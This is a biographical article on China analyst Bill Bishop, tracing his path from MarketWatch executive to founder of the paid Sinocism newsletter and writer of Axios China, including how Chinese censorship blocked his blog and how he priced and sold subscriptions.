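# Bill Bishop: from internet entrepreneur to the Sinocism China newsletter

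## Chinese studies and the founding of MarketWatch, 1989–2004

Bill Bishop is an American media entrepreneur and China analyst who lives in Washington and writes Sinocism, a subscription newsletter on Chinese politics, business and technology. Each issue combines his commentary with links to the day's important news in English and Chinese. The newsletter's subscription page, *Get smarter about China*, puts the readership of his newsletters at nearly 400,000, including diplomats, investors, policymakers and journalists. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, finds Sinocism essential and notes that Bishop's fluent Chinese lets him summarise Chinese reports as well as American ones. According to the online magazine ChinaFile, Evan Osnos of the *New Yorker* once called him "the China watcher's China watcher". China watchers interpret Chinese politics for outsiders, largely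 from official documents and state media. Bishop became one at around forty, after learning Chinese, trying journalism, giving it up for lack of money, and spending seven years on the business side of a financial news website.

### Peking University, Taiwan and the *Baltimore Sun*

Bishop began studying Chinese at Middlebury College in Vermont and spent the spring 1989 semester of his junior year at Peking University. He had about three weeks of classes. He told Brian Morrissey, host of the media-business podcast *The Rebooting Show*, that his teachers were graduate students who went on strike soon after the Lunar New Year holiday to join the democracy protests. CBS News hired him to help it report on the demonstrations in Tiananmen Square, according to a 2017 profile by Substack, the company that delivers his newsletter and collects the subscriptions. The demonstrations ended in the massacre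 of 4 June.

After graduating, he spent a year in Taiwan. He then returned to Beijing and stayed from autumn 1991 to summer 1993, according to *Bill Bishop*, a short biography from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. He thought he might want to be a journalist. He first found work translating Chinese literature, then spent about 18 months as news assistant to the *Baltimore Sun*'s bureau chief. He eventually decided that he needed to make some money and that journalism was not the way to do it.

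Bishop attended graduate school at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS) in Washington, where he recalls concentrating on the Chinese economy and elite politics, meaning the dealings among the country's top leaders. Most biographies describe his master's degree as one in China Studies, but MarketWatch.com's *Form 10-K/A* (2004), an amended annual report to the US securities regulator, lists it as International Economics. Either label fits that focus. According to ChinaFile, he studied Chinese formally for six academic years in all.

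He considered working in government, but in his second year, 1994–95, the State Department cancelled its foreign service exam to save money, and he began calling around for a job. The father of a man he had played soccer with in college had bought Data Broadcasting Corporation (DBC), of San Mateo, California, out of bankruptcy. Bishop told Morrissey that the company had "a China thing", and in August 1995 it hired him as "the China guy".

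### How a free quote page became MarketWatch

DBC sold stock prices. Its best-known product was QuoTrek, a handheld receiver that picked up real-time quotes from a spare part of the FM radio signal. A subscription cost $200 or $300 a month, of which about $150 went to the stock exchanges for the data. A Bloomberg terminal, the desktop machine that professional traders used for prices and news, cost $2,000 or $3,000 a month. These figures are Larry Kramer's, from Riptide's *Larry Kramer* (2013), part of an oral history of journalism's collision with digital technology. Kramer, a former editor of the *San Francisco Examiner*, ran news and sports at DBC and became Bishop's boss.

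Kramer had already learned who would pay for information by selling sports data. In the early 1990s, he had started a company that sent live scores and betting odds to a handheld device. Thousands of people signed up for a free two-month trial, but when he asked for about $80 a month, most told him they loved it and sent it back, even after he cut the price to $49. The customers who stayed were bookmakers and heavy gamblers, who would pay to see the odds move a little early. He came to think that financial news also had a small group who would pay almost anything to get it at once, and a much larger group, many with plenty of money in the market, who would take it only if it was free.

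The web gave DBC a way to reach the larger group. A few employees had begun, more or less unofficially, to put stock prices on a site called DBC Online. The prices were 15 minutes late, but they were free, which was rare, and nearly a million people visited. Because other sites could offer the same quotes, Kramer's team added news, so that a visitor could click on a stock and read stories about it. The timing was good, because discount brokers such as Schwab and E*Trade were attracting people who traded from home and had nobody to call for advice. Kramer reckoned that these people wouldn't pay much for information, since most of them traded too little to tell whether it was helping, so the money would have to come from advertisers.

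Bishop told Morrissey that he thought Kramer was the smartest person in the company, "so I went with him". Bishop and Kramer wrote the business plan for what became MarketWatch. By 1997 Bishop was director of DBC Online.

Bishop argues that a free site could compete with Bloomberg and the *Wall Street Journal* because they could not copy it without hurting their own businesses. Dow Jones, the *Journal*'s publisher, relied partly on subscriptions, and every article it gave away gave readers less reason to subscribe. Bloomberg had the same problem on a larger scale, since each terminal brought in thousands of dollars a month. A newcomer had no such income to lose, so it could aim for a far bigger audience and sell advertising. According to Bishop, Kramer used to thank God for Dow Jones's obsession with its paywall.

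The argument explains why the big publishers held back, but not why this free site did well and others did not, since plenty of companies were offering free financial news by then. Bishop credits the brand and the money, which both came largely from CBS. An unknown website had little hope of passing for a trusted news organisation, so Kramer looked for a well-known partner. CBS had no financial news online. Kramer told the network that its brand would save him ten years of growth and probably $100 million in spending.

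The founding contract between CBS, DBC and the new MarketWatch.com LLC is dated 29 October 1997 (FindLaw, *Contribution Agreement*, 1997). *CBS News and Data Broadcasting Launch CBS MarketWatch* (Writers Write, 1997) reported that CBS would contribute its newsgathering, viewers and marketing, while DBC would supply the basic internet technology. Under the licence in force from 1999, MarketWatch owed CBS 8% of its gross revenue up to $50 million and 6% above that for use of the CBS name. CBS also kept significant control over how the site used the network's logo and television news.

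Biographies usually call Bishop a co-founder of MarketWatch. The *Form 10-K/A* uses the word "founder" only for Kramer, and Bishop also used it for Kramer when talking to Morrissey. But Bishop had helped write the plan, and he was vice president of business development from the company's first day. "Co-founder" seems fair if it isn't taken to mean that the idea was his or that he ran the company.

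### The share offering and the crash

MarketWatch went public in January 1999, in the first American offering of the year. CNNfn's *Marketwatch IPO opens eyes* (1999) reports that the company sold 2.75 million shares at $17 each, raising $46.75 million. On 15 January, the first day of trading, the price reached $130 before falling to $97.50, up 474% from the offering price. Only theglobe.com, an internet company that had gone public two months earlier, had ever risen by a larger percentage on its first day.

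MarketWatch was a small business. In 1998 it lost $12.4 million on revenue of $7 million, according to CNN Money's *MarketWatch posts 4Q loss* (1999). Some of that loss was not cash, because the company had to record $2.1 million of advertising contributed by CBS as an expense in the fourth quarter. CBS News, covering its own affiliate's offering, quoted an analyst who expected no profit before 2002 but thought the CBS connection set the company apart from other inflated internet stocks.

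MarketWatch made its first quarterly profit, $854,000, in the last three months of 2002, as MediaPost's *MarketWatch.com Reports Positive Financials* (2003) recorded. It had needed heavy investment to get there, including about $86 million more from its two main shareholders in May 2000. Olavsrud's *MarketWatch.com Gets $86 Million from CBS, DBC* (2000) described that investment as a mixture of cash and advertising. The share price collapsed with the rest of the dot-com market, and by the end of 2000 it was about 97% below its first-day close. At the end of 2003 the company was slightly profitable but still had accumulated losses of $248 million.

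### Bishop's job, and the price of a newsletter

Bishop first worked on partnerships at MarketWatch and was never one of its journalists. He became an executive vice president in February 2000, took on product development as well that October, and became executive vice president and general manager in June 2001.

Bishop's early work at MarketWatch included helping to set up FT MarketWatch, a joint venture for European investors with the *Financial Times* and its owner, Pearson. He recalls, perhaps with some exaggeration, that they signed the deal on the day the market collapsed. He also looked into an Asian edition and spent a lot of time studying the advertising revenue of English-language publications such as the *Wall Street Journal*'s Asian edition. He found that the advertising market was very small and depended on travel companies. This was discouraging for MarketWatch, but the research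 was useful later, when he had to estimate how many people might pay to read about China in English.

In his last years at MarketWatch, Bishop ran the consumer website, including its advertising. His team sold a full-screen advertisement that appeared on the front page and another, which he remembers as being for an airline, that slid down the page as the reader watched. *Adweek* published an article about the second one. Bishop remembers an audience in the tens of millions in a good month, but Dow Jones's 2004 figure of 8 million unique visitors a month is safer.

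He also ran a small subscription business, the part of his job most relevant to his later work. Investment newsletters were a long-established business, worth several hundred million dollars a year by his estimate. Publishers still mailed many of them in print once a month, and sending a PDF was considered daring. MarketWatch bought the *Hulbert Financial Digest*, which rated the advice in other newsletters, hoping to become the industry's referee. By 2004 it was also selling titles such as *Retirement Weekly* and *ETF Trader*.

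Bishop concluded from this that newsletter pricing works like a barbell, with demand at both ends and little in the middle, which he called a "dead zone". A newsletter could find many subscribers at up to about $200 a year. Fewer people bought at prices between $200 and $800 or $900, which felt high to an individual but didn't suggest something a professional had to have. At around $5,000, a different set of customers, including hedge funds, would subscribe.

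This is one executive's memory of research from the early 2000s, and he told Morrissey that he had not repeated it in a long time. He has published no sales figures to support it, but it matches what Kramer had seen with sports scores, where the general audience and the gamblers were separate markets with hardly anyone between them. MarketWatch also stayed at the cheaper end of the market after Bishop left. In 2010 it launched an investing newsletter at $199 a year, a price reported in Talking Biz News' *Why isn't Willard's new deal with Marketwatch.com at FoxBusiness.com?* (2010).

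Bishop also learned at MarketWatch how hard it was to charge for newsletters. The company needed software to take payments and keep track of subscribers, and because nobody sold it ready-made in those years, MarketWatch built its own for more than $1 million. Bishop called it "a nightmare". A listed company could afford that, but the expense would have stopped a single writer from starting. When Bishop began charging for Sinocism, he left the payment system to Substack.

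### The sale to Dow Jones

By 2004 online advertising had recovered, and Dow Jones, famous for its paywall, had more advertisers than its sites had room for, according to *online gold mine*, an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. On 14 November it agreed to buy MarketWatch for $18 a share in cash. In its announcement, MarketWatch (2004) valued the deal at about $519 million, or $463 million after subtracting its cash. The share price was one dollar more than the public had paid in 1999. Bishop regards that as a victory, considering what had happened in between.

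Dow Jones (2004) counted more than 700,000 paying subscribers to the *Journal*'s site and about 3 million monthly visitors across its online network, against MarketWatch's 8 million. The *Journal*'s paid site had survived alongside free news, but MarketWatch had attracted a larger audience that the *Journal* had never reached, and Dow Jones found it easier to buy that audience than to build one. Most of the advertising money that publishers were waiting for later went to the big internet platforms, and Bishop told Morrissey he was thankful not to be running an advertising-funded financial site now.

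Dow Jones bought MarketWatch in a sale that closed on 21 January 2005, though several biographies of Bishop name CBS as the buyer. His own introduction to Sinocism's readers describes MarketWatch as "later acquired by CBS", and *Bill Bishop*, a profile from the 21st Century China Center at the University of California, San Diego, repeats the phrase. CBS was a founding shareholder but never acquired the company. In March 2004 it held 22.9% of the stock, the same share as Pearson. When the sale closed, CBS gave up its shares for $18 each, like the other shareholders, and MarketWatch became a wholly owned subsidiary of Dow Jones. *Schedule 13D* (2005), a filing by CBS's parent company, Viacom, confirms this. The error probably arose because MarketWatch operated for years as CBS MarketWatch. Viacom also bid for the company but lost to Dow Jones.

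While the sale was going through, Bishop left to join a friend's start-up in Beijing. After seven years, he was ready for something else.

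## Beijing and the start of Sinocism, 2005–2015

### Red Mushroom Studios

Bishop settled in Beijing in mid-2005, where he joined a friend who had already started and sold an online game company in China. The new company, Red Mushroom Studios, developed and operated online games, and ChinaFile lists Bishop as its chief executive. About three years after he settled in Beijing, the company no longer existed.

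Bishop blames himself and his partners for the studio's failure. "We were idiots," he told Morrissey, explaining that the market was big but they didn't execute. He says the money ran out in the second quarter of 2008, and he rules out both Chinese regulation and the financial crisis as causes. Substack, in a profile of Bishop as its first customer, blames changes in technology and in what consumers wanted, and says the studio closed in 2009. The two explanations are compatible, since misjudging what players want is a form of bad execution. The 2008 date is more likely because Bishop's recollection is more specific, but he is shaky on other dates from this period, and the formal winding-up could have run into 2009.

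He lost a lot of money and was low for some time. He had small children, and his wife, an entrepreneur, was so busy that he felt he couldn't take a full-time job. They stayed in Beijing, where he looked after the children and found work that fitted around them. ChinaFile describes him as a consultant on China and an investor in and adviser to several start-ups, but doesn't name the start-ups. He also considered starting an English-language information service about technology. He now mentions that idea and his research at MarketWatch when explaining why a publisher must work out the number of possible customers before hiring anyone.

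### Two blogs

Bishop began blogging mainly to have something to do. His first blog, DigiCha, covered digital media and the internet in China. In the opening post of Sinocism (2010), he said he wanted a separate place for broader subjects. He wrote that the name was not a real word but suggested his mixed feelings, because he loved a lot about the country and distrusted much of the hype about it. When a reader later asked what the name meant, Bishop answered "Nothing in particular" and said he had just wanted something that sounded Chinese without having "China" in it.

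Much of the early output was links. Bishop described in *Curating news about China* how WordPress plug-ins turned the articles he was sharing into two daily lists. Politics, economics, culture and foreign policy went on Sinocism, and internet stories went on DigiCha. One of the Sinocism lists, *Readings for 2010-09-12* (2010), was made automatically from his tweets. It includes an article on the American congressman John Boehner's ties to lobbyists, to which Bishop added "bought & paid for. like all of them".

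Bishop saw two weaknesses in Western coverage of China. He thought head offices drove much of it, so even very good reporters in Beijing had to write stories that matched the views of editors abroad. He also thought few reporters combined excellent Chinese with academic training and business experience, at a time when much of the news from China was business news. His own background came close to that combination, so he could supply some of what he found lacking. He read Chinese quickly, and he lived in Beijing when both Chinese and foreign residents talked more freely than they did later. He still depended on the correspondents he criticised, because many of his links led to their work.

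Sources disagree about when Sinocism began. CKGSB's *Up Close and at a Distance*, an interview published by a Chinese business school, gives 2010. Bishop's biography on his own site gives 2011, as does Substack. Bishop told Morrissey that he renamed and launched it in late 2011 or January 2012, but admitted he had forgotten the exact date. The blog's archive supports 2010, since its first post is from January of that year and the blog was already called Sinocism.

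The later dates may come from a restart. In an undated Sinocism post, *Daily China Readings are back*, Bishop announced that the daily links had returned after a break in the third quarter of the year. He was posting links in September 2010, so the break probably fell in 2011, and a return that autumn or winter would fit what he told Morrissey. The newsletter started after the blog, in the spring of 2012.

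### Bo Xilai and the block

At the beginning of 2012, most observers expected Xi Jinping to become leader of the Communist Party later that year. Then scandal brought down Bo Xilai, the party chief of Chongqing and one of the country's most prominent politicians. The authorities put him under investigation, and it turned out that his wife had killed a British man, Neil Heywood. Bishop was well placed to write about these events because he had a blog, graduate training in elite politics and well-informed friends in Beijing.

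Chinese readers had trouble finding out what was going on. GreatFire (2012), a group that monitors Chinese internet censorship, found that by mid-April Sina Weibo, a Twitter-like service, was blocking searches for Bo, for Heywood and for the police chief who had set off the scandal. Sina and its rival Tencent had also turned off comments on their services for three days from 31 March.

A friend of Bishop's with many millions of Weibo followers, among the most on the platform, posted a link to one of his articles about the affair. The blog had more visitors than ever for about 12 hours. Then the Great Firewall, the Chinese state's system for blocking foreign websites, cut off access to it. Bishop remembers the block starting in March or early April, and GreatFire's monitoring dates it to the end of March. Sinocism was already more than two years old by then, although Substack's profile puts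 the government's action "after a few months".

The Weibo link seems the likelier cause of the block, which came after a sudden crowd of Chinese readers arrived on a foreign blog about Bo, but nobody outside the censorship system can confirm this. GreatFire recorded other blocks in the same week, including Netflix on 26 March and the encrypted version of YouTube on 29 March, so Sinocism may instead have been caught in a wider tightening.

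Bishop needed another way to reach people in China. He was already using FeedBurner, a Google service that managed his blog's RSS feed and could also email new posts automatically to anyone who signed up. He turned on the email option, so readers in China could get his posts in their inboxes even though the firewall blocked sinocism.com. That April, GreatFire launched a tool that used the same gap in the firewall. Users emailed it the address of a blocked page, and it sent the page back as a PDF.

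*Curating news about China* and *Daily China Readings are back* had both offered email alongside RSS, but in 2012 email went from being one of several ways to follow the Sinocism blog to being the main product. In *A letter to readers*, written when he was about to start charging, Bishop recalled that the newsletter had begun as a workaround with a few dozen readers. But some messages never reached users of QQ Mail, Tencent's email service, and one reader complained of being unable to subscribe with a QQ address at all.

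Bishop soon decided that a newsletter was much better than a blog, even for readers who had no firewall to get around. People have to remember to visit a blog, while a newsletter arrives in an inbox they check anyway. They can also reply to it. Many of those who replied to Bishop knew a lot about China, and what they told him improved his understanding of the news. People with sensitive jobs are more likely to send a private reply than to comment on a blog post. The main drawback was that he couldn't correct an email once he had sent it.

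### What readers received

By 2013 each daily issue opened with Bishop's comments and eight leading stories, followed by sections on business, politics, foreign affairs and other subjects. He didn't try to write a long essay every day. He told Morrissey that China was too big and complicated, and that he was "not smart enough" to produce a useful one three times a week. He left many of the Chinese articles untranslated, reasoning that anyone serious about China ought to be able to read them.

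The issue of 27 November 2013 shows how this worked. China had just declared an air defence identification zone over the East China Sea, where it expected foreign aircraft to identify themselves, and the United States had flown two B-52 bombers through it. Bishop linked to American and British reports, a Hong Kong newspaper's interviews with Chinese government advisers, and a Chinese-language article from the *Global Times* site. Beside the *Global Times* link, he noted that Chinese news sites had so far described the flight only by quoting foreign media. Beijing had not yet officially reacted, and someone who read only the English reports would have missed how cautiously the Chinese press was handling the story.

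He also looked for meaning in appointments. In March 2013 Jiang Jiemin left the top job at the state oil company CNPC for another senior post, running the agency that supervises state-owned companies. Bishop noticed that Jiang had not also become the agency's party secretary, and took this as a sign that Jiang would soon be in trouble and that the leadership wanted him away from his supporters in the oil industry. A corruption investigation followed. This account comes from Bishop himself, in a later reply to a reader, and people remember their correct predictions better than their wrong ones. Still, his reasoning is a clear example of how China watchers use their knowledge of which titles usually go together to ask why one is missing.

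From August 2010, Bishop also appeared on the Sinica Podcast, a weekly discussion of Chinese current affairs recorded by foreigners in Beijing. In 2012 and 2013, while building the newsletter from Beijing, he wrote a column called China Insider for DealBook, the *New York Times*'s financial news service. By the end of that period, China's firewall was also blocking the *Times*. The last regular daily issue of Sinocism included a Reuters report in which the paper's chief executive, Mark Thompson, complained in November 2013 that it couldn't "be seen officially inside China".

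### Asking for money

While in Beijing, Bishop tried to earn money from Sinocism. He ran Google ads for about a week and estimated that they would bring in about $10 a month. He also tried charging for his daily links, but wrote in *Daily China Readings are back* that he hadn't expected many people to pay and that "even then my expectations were not met". A reader of that post suggested adding a PayPal donation box to the site, and Bishop replied that the idea was interesting.

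Donations became the third method, and the only one that brought in much money. He joked that since he lived in a socialist country, he might as well take a socialist approach and give everyone the newsletter, letting those who wanted to pay do so. In the 28 November issue of Sinocism (2012), he told nearly 6,000 daily readers that he would probably give up the daily edition by the end of December unless he reached his target. He asked for as little as 20 cents a day. He explained that he had resisted a paywall because many of his readers were at universities and he wished he'd had something like the newsletter as a student.

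The daily edition continued after that appeal and kept growing. According to Substack, donations brought in $100,000 in one year, a respectable income for a one-man newsletter. But Bishop had to hold what amounted to a pledge drive every quarter, and he got tired of begging.

By the following autumn, Bishop had decided to make the newsletter weekly. Some supportive readers persuaded him to ask for money once more, and in Sinocism (2013) for 31 October, he gave everyone until Monday, 4 November, to sign up for regular payments. If too few did, he would charge none of them and end the daily edition in late November. The list had grown to 13,500. Bishop acknowledged the free-rider problem. Readers would wonder why they should pay when others didn't, he wrote, and "that is a social issue I can not fix". He refused to run a subscription-only service or manage two versions of the newsletter.

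Bishop reported in Sinocism (2013) on 3 November that nearly 300 people had responded to his appeal, less than half the number he needed. He returned the new contributions and cancelled all existing recurring payments. In *Sinocism Publishes Last Daily Edition, Moves to Weekly Format* (2013), an article in the local English-language magazine The Beijinger, he said that only 3% of those who had never contributed were willing to do so, and that 6% would have kept the daily going. If the count and the percentages are both right, he was appealing to about 10,000 people and fell short by about 300.

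Bishop told The Beijinger that the response "made it clear that most people did not find it worth paying for", but the appeal can't really show that, because readers who ignored it would get the same email as those who paid, as long as enough others gave. Readers also had only a few days to decide, and those who remembered the previous year's warning had seen the daily edition continue. One subscriber told him that people like himself forgot when they had last contributed, and that he would pay a compulsory fee without hesitation. A commenter on The Beijinger's article said that people never value what is free and that Bishop should charge 30 yuan.

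The last regular daily issue of Sinocism went to 14,230 people on 27 November 2013. Bishop thought it might be a good day for an American in Beijing to stop publishing on current events, with US B-52s in the news. Kaiser Kuo, a host of the Sinica Podcast, told The Beijinger that the newsletter had saved him "countless hours" and that few people could do what Bishop did.

A weekly edition, with occasional extra issues, replaced the daily one. Bishop eventually got bored, saw that nobody else had filled the gap, and started again in about 2015. This time he took no money. When readers asked how to contribute, he told them that too few people would pay enough to justify the full-time commitment that payment would require. Keeping the newsletter free also let him skip issues. One subscriber who had received nothing for a week learned that Bishop had been busy with other things. The list still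 grew to nearly 28,000, about twice its size when the daily edition stopped.

### Leaving Beijing

Bishop moved back to the United States in the summer of 2015. The Sinica Podcast marked the move with an episode, which ChinaFile published on 31 August as *A 'China Watcher's China Watcher' Decamps* (2015). ChinaFile said that he planned to live in America with his family for the next few years and that the episode was not the usual "Why I Am Leaving China" announcement. Bishop explained why he expected relations between the United States and China to become more strained. The episode's recommendations included his own essay on James Mann's *The China Fantasy*, a book he called prescient. It had disputed the common American belief that trade would make China more democratic.

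The censors had blocked his website, but Bishop does not say the authorities drove him out. In *The original Substacker* (Turvill, 2021), an interview for the British trade publication *Press Gazette*, he recalled no apparent trouble while he lived in Beijing, possibly because he was "never officially recognised as a journalist". By the time of the interview, he thought the risk had changed. He told Turvill that he would not be writing the newsletter if he still lived there, because it would cause him "all sorts of problems".

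## The paid newsletter and Axios China, 2015–2019

### Thompson's case for charging

Back in Washington, Bishop was still sending out Sinocism for free. Around 2015 he got to know Ben Thompson, who made his living from subscriptions to Stratechery and told Bishop he was crazy not to charge. Bishop calls Thompson the godfather of paid newsletters outside finance.

As Bishop retold it to Morrissey, Thompson argued that someone who writes about growing vegetables may have few potential customers in any one town, but online the whole world can subscribe, and one more email costs almost nothing to send. The number of such narrow subjects is almost unlimited, and a writer who becomes one of the most respected names in one of them can make a living from it. Bishop already had the name and the readers, and Thompson said he was giving up huge amounts of money by not charging for the newsletter.

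Bishop's research at MarketWatch had suggested otherwise, since he had found very little advertising in English-language publications about Asia. But advertisers want readers in the places where they do business, so it is hard to sell them a scattered audience. Morrissey recalled showing Swedish readers advertisements for companies that didn't operate in Sweden, and hoping the advertisers wouldn't ask. Subscriptions avoid this problem because a Swedish subscriber pays the same as an American one.

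Thompson also told Bishop that at some point not reading Stratechery had become a liability at work, because everyone else was reading it. Most of Bishop's donors had given because they wanted the newsletter to exist. People who need a newsletter for their jobs are easier to keep as customers, and their employers may well pay for it.

Bishop believes that both readers and advertisers will spend more on technology than on China, so Thompson's success was weak evidence of how big Sinocism's market would be. Bishop did no market research before he launched. He guessed from experience that there was a small market, and he now says he underestimated it. His other reason for getting serious, he says, was that he had his children's tuition to pay.

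### From WordPress to Substack

By then Bishop was writing each issue in WordPress and emailing it through Mailchimp. In 2016, with a little help from Thompson, he worked out how to add Memberful, which would take payments and keep track of who had paid. Bishop called the setup a "kludgy hack". Every new subscription or cancellation would have to pass correctly from one service to another.

Bishop meant to launch the paid newsletter in early 2017, but he put it off while he helped his parents, who both had health problems. Hamish McKenzie, a former reporter who had once interviewed him, thought the awkward software was also holding him up. McKenzie and Chris Best, the founders of Substack, suspected that few writers copied Ben Thompson's paid newsletter, Stratechery, because the tools were too hard to use. In early June 2017, McKenzie emailed Bishop, offered him "Stratechery as a Service"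 and asked whether he wanted to be the first customer. Bishop remembers hearing from him in April or early May, but June is more likely because McKenzie quotes the email in a post for Substack's fifth anniversary.

Bishop said in Substack's launch profile that he had already considered Patreon and Medium, but neither combined publishing and payments the way he needed. He thought Best had the technical skill to build a serious platform, and that founders with only one customer would build whatever that customer wanted.

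Besides Bishop, McKenzie and Best had a second customer lined up, a basketball writer who wanted to add subscriptions to a website he had designed himself, and they were struggling to make one product that suited both men. On the trip to Washington when they planned Bishop's publication with him in a Starbucks, they decided to drop the basketball project and build for writers who wanted to do no technical work. Bishop got the large Verdana type he liked and centred subheadings in his emails. He also nudged Substack into answering his subscribers' customer-service questions, which it later did for every writer. He tried a test version in August.

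### The first day's revenue

Bishop started offering paid subscriptions on 15 October 2017, according to Substack (2021). He had imported a list of just over 30,000 people, and he charged $11 a month or $118 a year for the daily newsletter. By the end of the day he had more than $100,000 in revenue. McKenzie writes as if Bishop had already received all of this money, but Bishop described it to Turvill as revenue "for the year", which probably counts 12 months of payments from monthly subscribers who had so far paid for one.

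$100,000 is equal to about 850 annual subscriptions at $118 each, or 2.8% of the list. This is an estimate, since Bishop has not published the mix of annual, monthly and group subscriptions. If everyone had paid monthly, about 760 people would have been enough.

The percentage is close to the 3% who answered his failed appeal in 2013, but the list was now more than twice as long, and in one day he took in as much as he had in a year of donations. Only paying subscribers got the daily edition, so readers could no longer rely on others to fund it.

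Bishop aimed for 2,500 subscribers within a few months, a little over 8% of the list. At the launch price, they would bring in about $295,000 a year. In 2023 he told Morrissey that he kept about 85 cents of each dollar, which would leave him roughly $250,000 before tax and his own expenses. Both figures are estimates that assume everyone paid the full annual price.

Substack took 10 of the missing 15 cents, and the rest covered card-processing charges, refunds and disputed payments. Bishop reckoned that any other system would have cost him at least 7% or 8%, plus whatever he had to pay for customer support. On $295,000, Substack's service cost perhaps $22,000 a year more than the cheapest alternative. That was a good price for someone who had watched MarketWatch spend over $1 million on subscription software, although a percentage fee grows with the business even if the writer needs no more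 help.

Bishop briefly imagined getting as many new subscribers every day, but by the third day he realized he wouldn't, and growth became what he calls "a slog". He would probably have given up if the first couple of days had been disappointing. In the free weekly edition for 4 November, Bishop (2017) announced that the price of the daily would rise to $15 a month or $168 a year on 18 November. People who signed up before then would keep the old rate at least through 2018. The new annual price was still below $200, the point at which his MarketWatch research showed demand fell. He had also chosen a price that nearly all his readers could expense without asking permission.

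Four months after the launch, Bishop insisted on joining Substack's funding round as an angel investor. McKenzie says he asked within days of the launch, and both accounts may be right if he had to wait for the round. Bishop has had a financial interest in Substack whenever he has praised it since. Substack also benefited from his success, as its founders cited his revenue when they applied to the start-up programme Y Combinator in late 2017. The first-day figure therefore comes from Bishop and Substack, who both gained from publicising it. They agree on the amount, but Bishop has never disclosed the newsletter's total earnings.

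### A free weekly and a paid daily

Bishop was nervous about putting the daily edition behind a paywall because he would lose touch with most of his mailing list. He planned to keep those readers with a free weekly, and within a month of the launch he had moved it to Axios, an American news site known for very short, bullet-pointed articles. Axios sent out the first issue of Axios China on 10 November 2017 (Axios, 2017).

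Bishop wanted a bigger audience, but general news about China is plentiful and people won't pay for it, and making the daily more general would have made it less valuable to specialists. Having two newsletters eased this problem, which he still struggles with, by letting him serve both groups. Axios China usually had about eight items, some of them from Axios colleagues, with labels such as "Why it matters" and, for his own opinion, "My thought bubble". He also included items on three American college basketball players arrested for shoplifting in Hangzhou and an Australian television thriller he had watched in a few days.

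The paid daily was much harder to read. The 13 May 2019 issue of Sinocism included long passages of untranslated Chinese from party announcements. Bishop also named the editor he had heard was behind a pseudonymous commentary in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper. The leadership had just announced a political education campaign for party members, days after trade talks with the United States broke down. Bishop thought the two were very unlikely to be connected, because such campaigns take a while to plan.

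Bishop sometimes shared some of this analysis with free readers. In Axios (2018) for 29 June, he examined the official account of a foreign-policy conference that Xi had chaired. The phrase "period of strategic opportunity", which the leadership had used since at least 2002, was missing, and "historical juncture" appeared repeatedly. Bishop took this as a sign of confidence and told readers to expect a more assertive China. The wording alone can't prove that the leaders were confident, since they might also have dropped the old phrase if they thought their opportunities were shrinking.

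Bishop also used the weekly to advertise the daily. In the second issue, he reminded readers that the launch price would expire that night, and by October 2018 he was offering Axios readers 20% off.

### The trade war

Axios China began as Donald Trump was finishing a visit to Beijing. Xi's flattery had included the first dinner for a foreign leader in the Forbidden City since 1949, but Bishop doubted that Xi had "played" Trump. Trump had complained about Chinese trade practices for decades, so to Bishop the previous ten months of relative calm looked like the exception, and he thought a tougher policy might follow once Trump was home. He was unimpressed by the $250 billion in business deals announced there. Some, including a $37 billion Boeing order, repackaged earlier agreements, and others might never happen. A week later, in Axios (2017) for 17 November, he wrote that the United States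 felt close to a tipping point.

American tariffs on Chinese goods took effect on 6 July 2018. Bishop argued in Axios (2018) that day that the trade dispute was unlike earlier ones with Japan or Europe because China was a strategic competitor in almost every domain. He wrote that negotiators might settle the trade issues, but the causes of the conflict would remain.

He included technology among those causes. In the same issue, he reported that Tsinghua University in Beijing was opening an artificial intelligence institute that would work with Google, and that Google's AI chief, Jeff Dean, was joining a university advisory committee. Alongside this news, he quoted a translated article in which a Tsinghua vice president described plans for a military AI laboratory. Bishop called the announcement another example of an "increasingly fraught" technology relationship, but he did not claim that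 Google was helping the military project.

Vice President Mike Pence widened the dispute on 4 October, in a speech accusing China of using its military, spies, economic power and propaganda against the United States. In Axios (2018) the next day, Bishop found the speech a useful account of American complaints but short on remedies. He thought the accusation that China was meddling in the midterm elections was weak, though he had heard that more evidence was still classified. He was more interested in how Beijing would interpret the speech. Xi and his advisers, he wrote, had only recently become convinced that the United States was determined to keep China down, and they would treat the speech as further proof. Readers had no way to check this judgement about a very secretive leadership.

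Two weeks later, on 19 October, Bishop opened Axios (2018) with "End of engagement", a headline from *The Economist*. Engagement was the long-standing American policy of building trade and other ties with China. Bishop had been hearing that the Chinese side hoped Trump and Xi would agree on the outline of a deal at the coming G20 summit and settle the details later. He was sceptical because this sounded like the usual Chinese way of negotiating with Washington. He thought Chinese officials now understood that American attitudes had fundamentally changed, so a deal would at best buy them time to prepare for worse relations.

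The two presidents reached some understandings in Argentina, including one on how much China would buy, according to the Chinese negotiator Liu He. Hopes of a full agreement rose again the following spring, but Axios (2019) reported on 5 April that an expected announcement of a signing summit had not come. Bishop didn't think economic pain would force Beijing to give in soon. His Axios author page, *Bill Bishop of Sinocism*, lists a 12 April article headed "The trade war isn't breaking China's economy". On 10 May, with no deal, Trump raised the tariff on $200 billion of Chinese goods to 25%.

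Bishop was right to expect a tougher American policy and to distrust reports of an imminent settlement. His larger claim, that a trade deal wouldn't fix the relationship, is harder to test because he could have reconciled it with either a deal or a breakdown. He was more useful when he told readers what to watch for. In July 2018 he noted that the Chinese media were fairly restrained about Trump, and that open encouragement of anti-American feeling would be a sign of worse to come. On 10 May 2019 he saw "some glimmers" of such encouragement (Axios, 2019). A social media account connected to an official newspaper had recalled that China and the United States negotiated while fighting for two of the nearly three years of the Korean War.

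He headed another item in that issue "A new type of Cold War", borrowing from Da Wei, a well-connected Chinese scholar of America. Da Wei had offered this as a pessimistic possibility. Bishop himself concluded that the two countries were heading for far more than trade problems.

### Leaving Axios

The 10 May issue was Bishop's last. The following Monday he told Sinocism's subscribers that leaving had been a hard decision because he was a great fan of Axios, but that he needed his Fridays back. He wanted time for longer-term work, and he was afraid of burning out and "letting you all down".

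Advertising had given Bishop little reason to stay at Axios. Axios had a sales team, which he lacked, but he told Morrissey that he had learned there what doesn't work "even when you have a sales team trying to sell stuff". He gave no figures, so it isn't clear how badly it went, but the result fits the thin advertising market he had found at MarketWatch.

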